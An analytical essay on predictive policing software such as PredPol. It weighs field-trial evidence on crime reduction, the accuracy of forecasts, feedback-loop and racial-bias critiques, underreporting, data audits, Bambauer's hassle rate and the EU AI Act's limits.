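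The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the predicted squares at roll-call and were asked to pay attention to them when they could. Another group also had a marked car dedicated to the squares, and a third had an unmarked car instead. The control districts had no access to the software. Each district with access got three squares for an eight-hour shift. The experiment ran for three months on property crime in 2015. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts and ran it for three months on violent crime.

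| Police response | Change in property crime against control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call briefing only | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
| Briefing and marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |
| Briefing and unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |

The marked-car result is encouraging but very uncertain (p = 0.208). Property crime was also about 40% less likely in the eight hours after the marked cars' shift, so there is no sign that offenders simply waited for the police to leave. No response showed a benefit for violent crime. The estimates for briefings and marked cars suggested increases, but there were again too few crimes to be sure. The five control districts together had 176 violent crimes during the experimental shifts, 24 of them in or next to predicted squares.

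In the control districts, the squares and their surroundings held about 14% of property crimes in about 7% of the area, roughly twice what an even spread would give. The software would probably have done better with fewer restrictions, since it had to choose three squares even in quiet districts and varied its choices slightly so that officers would not get bored. Even with better forecasts, a 31% fall, if real, could have come from the marked car alone, because no group had a marked car sent to ordinary hot spots. The briefing-only group comes closest to showing what a department gets if it buys forecasts and commits no extra patrols, and the experiment found no benefit there.

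### The same boxes with and without a prompt

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) separates the effect of a patrol prompt from the risk of the place. It studies a large American jurisdiction, unnamed by agreement, that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used to generate its daytime boxes, and officers began to receive a different set. PredPol kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes from the old set when officers received them with boxes from that set when officers did not, adjusting for each box's crime history.

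Prompting a patrol reduced serious property and violent crime by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly a third of the average of 9.3. However, the standard error is 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of 5.8. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes, since the total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell. With 24 boxes per district each day, the central estimate is about one serious crime prevented per district every two weeks.

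Without vehicle-location data, Jabri could not confirm that patrols followed the prompts. The best sign that they did is a rise in calls reporting shots fired, which Jabri attributes partly to officers being near enough to hear the shots. A second method, which compared boxes just above and below the software's cut-off, gave a larger reduction of 5.0 per 1,000. For this method, Jabri had to reconstruct PredPol's hidden risk scores with a neural network and discard the boxes the network misclassified, so the smaller estimate is safer to rely on.

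The benefit came with a racial disparity in arrests. For serious violent crime, the prompts cut arrests of white people in the boxes by 82% relative to the number expected without the prompts, but cut arrests of black people by only 8%. The evidence for this difference is suggestive in the boxes alone (p = 0.085) and stronger when the surrounding boxes are included (p = 0.019). The difference comes mainly from the fall in white arrests, since the study found no statistically clear rise in black arrests for these crimes. Arrests in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, rose disproportionately for black people (p = 0.047). There was no clear racial difference for serious property crime. These results are relevant to the feedback loops that critics describe, but they are also the developers' best independent evidence that patrols in predicted boxes deter crime.

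### How often the predictions came true

Forecasts are difficult to check once police act on them. When no crime occurs in a predicted area, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. The problem did not arise in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police bought PredPol's software but hardly ever used it to direct patrols. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for unpatrolled areas in 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime in type, place and time. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

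These figures are less bad than they sound because there were few crimes to predict. The software issued 80 predictions a day in a city that reported 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, little more than one a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. Crime was also rare in Jabri's larger city, with fewer than 10 serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift. A prediction of this kind means that a place is riskier than others, even though no crime will happen there on most days.

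The share of crimes predicted is more informative. The Markup found that predictions matched 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, even after its reporters slightly enlarged the boxes in the software's favor. They judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not calculate how many crimes random boxes would have matched, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The count also omits unreported crimes. The Plainfield results are good evidence against any promise to tell officers where a crime will occur that day, but they cannot show whether the software predicted crime better than a hot spot map.

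### Forecasts or patrols

If a count of last year's crimes would pick nearly the same boxes, the triggering term adds little, but the software may still be worth paying for. In the trials that compared the software with police analysts, the analysts in Los Angeles spent one and a half to two hours a day choosing boxes, and the analyst in Kent spent three to four. The software chose better boxes automatically. If Jabri's estimate is right, sending a patrol to a risky place prevents some crime there, however the place was identified.

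Benbouzid overstates the case when he calls the statistical accuracy of PredPol's claims unimportant. Even a well-supervised patrol can't prevent crime in a box where none would have occurred. In Southwest, about 1% of crime would have fallen in randomly chosen boxes, compared with 4.7% in the boxes the software chose. The forecast has to identify the hot spots, but a much simpler one may do so nearly as well.

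When SoundThinking took on PredPol's engineers and customers in 2023, its senior vice president Sam Klepper told The Markup that the company had no interest in the prediction model's source code and had not bought it. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab's forecasting model and had little use for another, so its decision does not show that PredPol's forecasts were poor. Sending the same patrol cars to the software's boxes on some days and to last year's busiest boxes on others would settle the dispute, but none of the field trials did this.

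## The critics' view: the software repeats police bias

The field trials and the Plainfield comparison scored forecasts against crimes the police had recorded. Critics object to these records. Police usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls them, but they learn of drug possession mainly by stopping and searching people. A map of drug offences therefore shows where officers have looked as well as where people have drugs. Software trained on such a map sends officers back to the same streets, where they find more drugs and add more records.

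This feedback loop can start from a very small difference in the records. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug use, but past patrols have recorded 51 offences in one and 49 in the other. The software sends the only available patrol to the first. Officers find another 50 offences there, so the count becomes 101 to 49 and the first neighbourhood's share rises from 51% to 67%. With no patrol in the second neighbourhood, police collect no records that could correct the error.

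Purves and Jenkins start their own account of the loop with accurate arrest data and an unbiased model, so a loop can form without prejudiced officers or bad records. Where police have long concentrated on poor and minority neighbourhoods, the loop continues that pattern. Marciniak reports that critics also fear that a computer's forecast makes the pattern look objective and encourages officers to be more aggressive.

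On 31 August 2016 the ACLU and 16 other organisations published a joint statement against predictive policing. The statement, which Benbouzid quotes, condemned the "systemic flaws, inherent bias, and lack of transparency" of the products and their vendors. Because PredPol did not publish its forecasts, outsiders who suspected a feedback loop had to build their own test.

### Drug crimes in Oakland

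For *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) took the algorithm that PredPol's founders had published and ran it on Oakland's police records of drug crimes from 2010 to predict where drug crimes would occur in 2011. In those records, West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had 200 times more reported drug arrests than other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

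For comparison, Lum and Isaac used census and public health data to estimate where people actually used drugs, and their estimates showed drug use across much of the city. The algorithm chose neighbourhoods that already appeared often in police records, and would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* concludes that the software would have "simply sent police back into the communities they were already over-policing". When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding additional crime in the places they were sent to, the algorithm chose those places more and more often.

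The estimates assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG defends this assumption in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, arguing that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The other incidents could include dealing in street markets that really are concentrated in a few places. HRDAG adds that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates, because using the algorithm makes even representative data unrepresentative.

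The critics' argument holds as long as patrols add to the records. But a patrol that deters burglars lowers the count in the area it covers, and the forecast then moves elsewhere. A loop therefore depends on patrols mostly discovering a type of crime rather than mostly preventing it. Officers discover drug possession by searching people, but they rarely come across a burglary in progress. The simulation is therefore good evidence against forecasting drug crimes from police records, but much weaker evidence about the burglary and car theft forecasts that PredPol was known for.

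It also used none of the company's real predictions. The Markup (2021) examined those predictions and found that they fell disproportionately on black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. PredPol had said that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other products. The finding shows that a program without race data can still treat neighbourhoods differently, since the location of past crimes can carry much the same information. Purves and Jenkins define bias as predicting crime in a place out of proportion to the crime that really happens there. The finding does not establish bias in that sense, because nobody has a count of the crimes that really happen.

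### The vendors' replies and the study of arrests

Vendors reply that their software learns mainly from crimes that the public reports. A data scientist told Marciniak that the company preferred calls from residents and was working towards using few or no officer-initiated incidents. This removes most of the feedback loop but makes the data messier, because several people may call about the same gunshot.

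Developers suggested two further safeguards to Marciniak. One is to add data that patrols cannot change, such as street lighting, weather and the number of people passing through. Purves and Jenkins warn that fixed features can create another kind of loop. A liquor store stays where it is for years, so a model that gives it a lot of weight may keep sending patrols there even if crime falls. If such stores are more common in minority neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods will also get more patrols. The other safeguard is to choose at random which of the high-risk boxes officers see. Purves and Jenkins similarly propose temporarily penalising places that patrols have just visited.

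PredPol's founders also ran their own study, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). It compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when police had the software's map with arrests on days when they had an analyst's. Across the three police divisions, the shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same on both kinds of day (p = 0.70). But only about 6% of the arrests on software days happened inside the boxes marked on the map, so the maps had little chance of affecting most of the arrests in the comparison.

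Inside the boxes the picture is different. The figures for North Hollywood are adjusted because it had fewer software days than analyst days.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in software's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

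Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, while total arrests in the divisions stayed level or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the greater amount of crime in the software's boxes, and the last two columns support this explanation because arrests per crime did not rise significantly anywhere. However, the researchers counted every type of crime in the police records, which may include offences that officers discovered themselves. Patrols that uncovered more offences would then raise both arrests and recorded crimes, so the effect would not show up in the ratio.

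Across the three divisions, arrests in the boxes rose from 82 to 182 for black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people, and from 20 to 32 for white people. Chance could explain the difference between the groups (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests of white people, the study could also have missed a sizeable difference. Even if each group's share of arrests had stayed the same, doubling the total would have doubled arrests of black people in those places.

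In the study, replacing an analyst with the software had no detectable effect on the racial mix of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot show whether the mix was fair, because an existing bias would affect arrests on both the analyst's days and the software's days. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The study does not test the loop in the Oakland simulation either, since the forecasts learned from reported crimes and not from arrests. For software that did learn from arrests, Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted", so the founders and their critics hold similar views on drug crimes. The later study of prompted patrols found a racial disparity in arrests for serious violent crime.

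### People who do not report crimes

In the 2016 essay, Benbouzid accepted that PredPol relied more on victims' complaints than on arrests, but he saw a different problem with complaints. Surveys about the crimes people have suffered show that some groups report far less than others. Some victims think the police can do nothing, and others have had bad experiences with them. The burglaries they don't report never enter the data, so the software directs protection to people who do report. Homicide is an exception, because the police learn of it without the victim's help.

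Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 70 in one and 40 in the other. The software ranks the first well above the second, although the risk is the same. If patrols in the first neighbourhood improve trust in the police, its residents may report an even larger share. Purves and Jenkins point out that a rise in calls can mean either more crime or more trust, and that a department needs regular surveys of residents to tell which.

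Exclusion and police discrimination are more compatible than Benbouzid allowed when he presented the first as the real problem and the second as a mistaken fear. The same neighbourhood can have too many patrols looking for drugs, because officers' own records overstate its share of drug crime, and too few protecting homes, because its residents have stopped calling. People who distrust the police because of frequent searches have a reason not to report a burglary. Benbouzid is right that a forecast built on burglary reports is more likely to produce exclusion than discrimination, but the officers who patrol the boxes may still discriminate.

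The two criticisms point to conflicting remedies, because dropping the crimes that officers discover weakens the feedback loop but makes the software depend entirely on who calls the police. Benbouzid's answer is to adjust for differences in reporting, which PredPol did not do. He cites a Boston study of residents' complaints about graffiti, potholes and broken street lights, in which the sociologist Robert Sampson and his colleagues corrected the counts for how readily each area complained.

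### Auditing the data

The developers in *To predict and to manage* look for ways to audit the data their software learns from. In the audit Purves and Jenkins describe, police record systems would label each crime as reported by the public or discovered by an officer, so that developers could leave out the crimes officers discovered. Many systems already do this, but not all. Developers would also test each added data source by running the forecast with and without it and by measuring how closely it tracks race. The location of pawn shops or multi-family housing, for example, may improve a forecast and also identify minority neighbourhoods. Developers can measure both effects, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

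An audit of police data also can't find burglaries that nobody reported. Finding those takes a survey of residents, and Purves and Jenkins note that detailed local surveys are expensive.

*Latency, uncertainty, contagion*, an article based on interviews with developers and police, is more suspicious of these reforms. It argues that companies have absorbed the criticism of biased crime data by moving to "risk" forecasts, which direct police to places such as bars, transit stops and mental health facilities. This warning is fair. Adding outside data as a safeguard can dilute the bias in arrest records, but it also gives the police new reasons to patrol places where nobody has reported a crime.

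### The hassle rate

The calculation of a reasonable amount of stop and frisk comes, in the seminar paper, from a law professor, Jane Bambauer. Benbouzid says only that it would be easy to build into the software's settings. Bambauer (2015), in *Hassle*, argues that courts pay attention to how often a search succeeds and neglect how many innocent people the police search. She measures the two separately:

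hit rate = C / S

hassle rate = (S − C) / (X − N)

S is the number of people the police stop, and C is the number of those people they catch with evidence of a crime. X is the population, and N is the number of offenders in it.

In an invented example, a city's police can either stop people throughout the city or concentrate on one district where forecasts show more crime.

| | Population (X) | Offenders (N) | Stopped (S) | Caught (C) | Hit rate | Hassle rate |
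|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 100,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| One district | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 9.2% |

Concentrating on the district catches as many offenders with half the stops, so the hit rate doubles. The number of innocent people stopped falls from 1,900 to 900, but all of them are now in one district, where an innocent resident has a 9.2% chance of being stopped, almost five times the chance under the citywide plan. If the department divided those 900 by the innocent population of the whole city, it would report a hassle rate of only 0.9%, which would hide the burden on the district that the measure is meant to reveal.

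Bambauer is aware of this and recommends comparing rates between groups. She cites a study that found Los Angeles police stopped 4,500 black residents per 10,000 and 1,750 white residents per 10,000. The figures also depend on officers recording their stops. If 31% of stops were missing, as in the New York audit, and those stops were fruitless as often as the others, a recorded hassle rate of 1.9% would correspond to an actual rate of about 2.8%.

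A stop programme must pass both of Bambauer's tests, with a hit rate high enough to justify suspicion and a hassle rate low enough to spare most innocent people. Both plans in the example would probably fail the hit-rate test. Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, told Benbouzid that federal judges surveyed on reasonable suspicion put it at about a 30% chance on average.

The second test matters most for common crimes. Bambauer imagines a profile in Boston that is right one time in three. If it led police to all of the city's 403 murderers in a year, they would also stop 806 innocent people, or about 0.13% of the population. If it led them to about 90,000 thieves, they would also stop 180,000 innocent people. Bambauer puts an innocent person's chance of being stopped in the second case at 28%, but she gets this by dividing by the city's whole population. Her own formula excludes the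 thieves from that total, which gives 33%.

Benbouzid defines the hassle rate correctly but then seems to confuse it with the hit rate. He writes that algorithms for predicting terrorism are unacceptable by their hassle rate because their many false positives give them a very low score. False positives lower the hit rate but raise the hassle rate, which should be low. Suppose a program flags 10,000 people in a country of 10 million and 50 of them are terrorists. The hit rate is very poor, at 0.5%, but the hassle rate is only about 0.1%. Bambauer makes a similar point about an American surveillance programme that wrongly collected up to 56,000 domestic communications a year. She calculates a hassle rate of 0.02% and doubts that it was high enough to justify the court's serious concern.

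Benbouzid's main objection is that the hassle rate is a calculation, not a legal principle or a rule of law. The police would work out an acceptable level of nuisance and adjust their behaviour to it, and judges would have only a marginal role. This differs somewhat from Bambauer's proposal. She would have courts apply the test, expects it to offer only "loose guidance" for now, and keeps the requirement of suspicion alongside it.

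The objection has more force against Bambauer's use of random selection. In an example from Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, the police have a study showing that drugs are likely in any room of a student residence. They pick ten rooms with a random number generator and promise to search no others. The hit rate is high and the hassle rate low, so Bambauer would issue the warrant. Yet the police know no more about the students in those ten rooms than about the others. If the law should require a reason to search a particular person, neither rate provides one.

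### Patrol as protection and as harm

Aaron Shapiro, whose 2019 article Marciniak quotes, doubts that any correction to the software can settle the dispute. He writes that patrol has "two fundamentally incommensurate but concurrent functions". It distributes safety as a public good, but people in marginalised communities also experience it as danger and abuse. When Benbouzid worries about exclusion, he treats a missing patrol as a loss, while critics concerned with bias treat an extra patrol as a harm. Better data could show where burglaries happen, but not whether residents will experience a patrol as protection or harm.

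This is a strong objection to the idea that an accurate forecast is automatically fair, but a weaker one to changing what officers do when they arrive. Purves and Jenkins cite survey evidence that formal contacts with police, such as questioning and arrests, lower residents' approval, while informal conversations raise it. A department could restrict stops inside the boxes and count those that still occur. One product manager told Marciniak that harm caused by police was harder to measure than a fall in crime, and that the company had not yet tried to measure it.

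Anyone who fully accepts Shapiro's objection has more reason to want a ban than a better audit. Marciniak wrote while the European Union was considering a complete ban on predictive policing, but the law it adopted is narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover software that only ranks places, as PredPol and HunchLab did.
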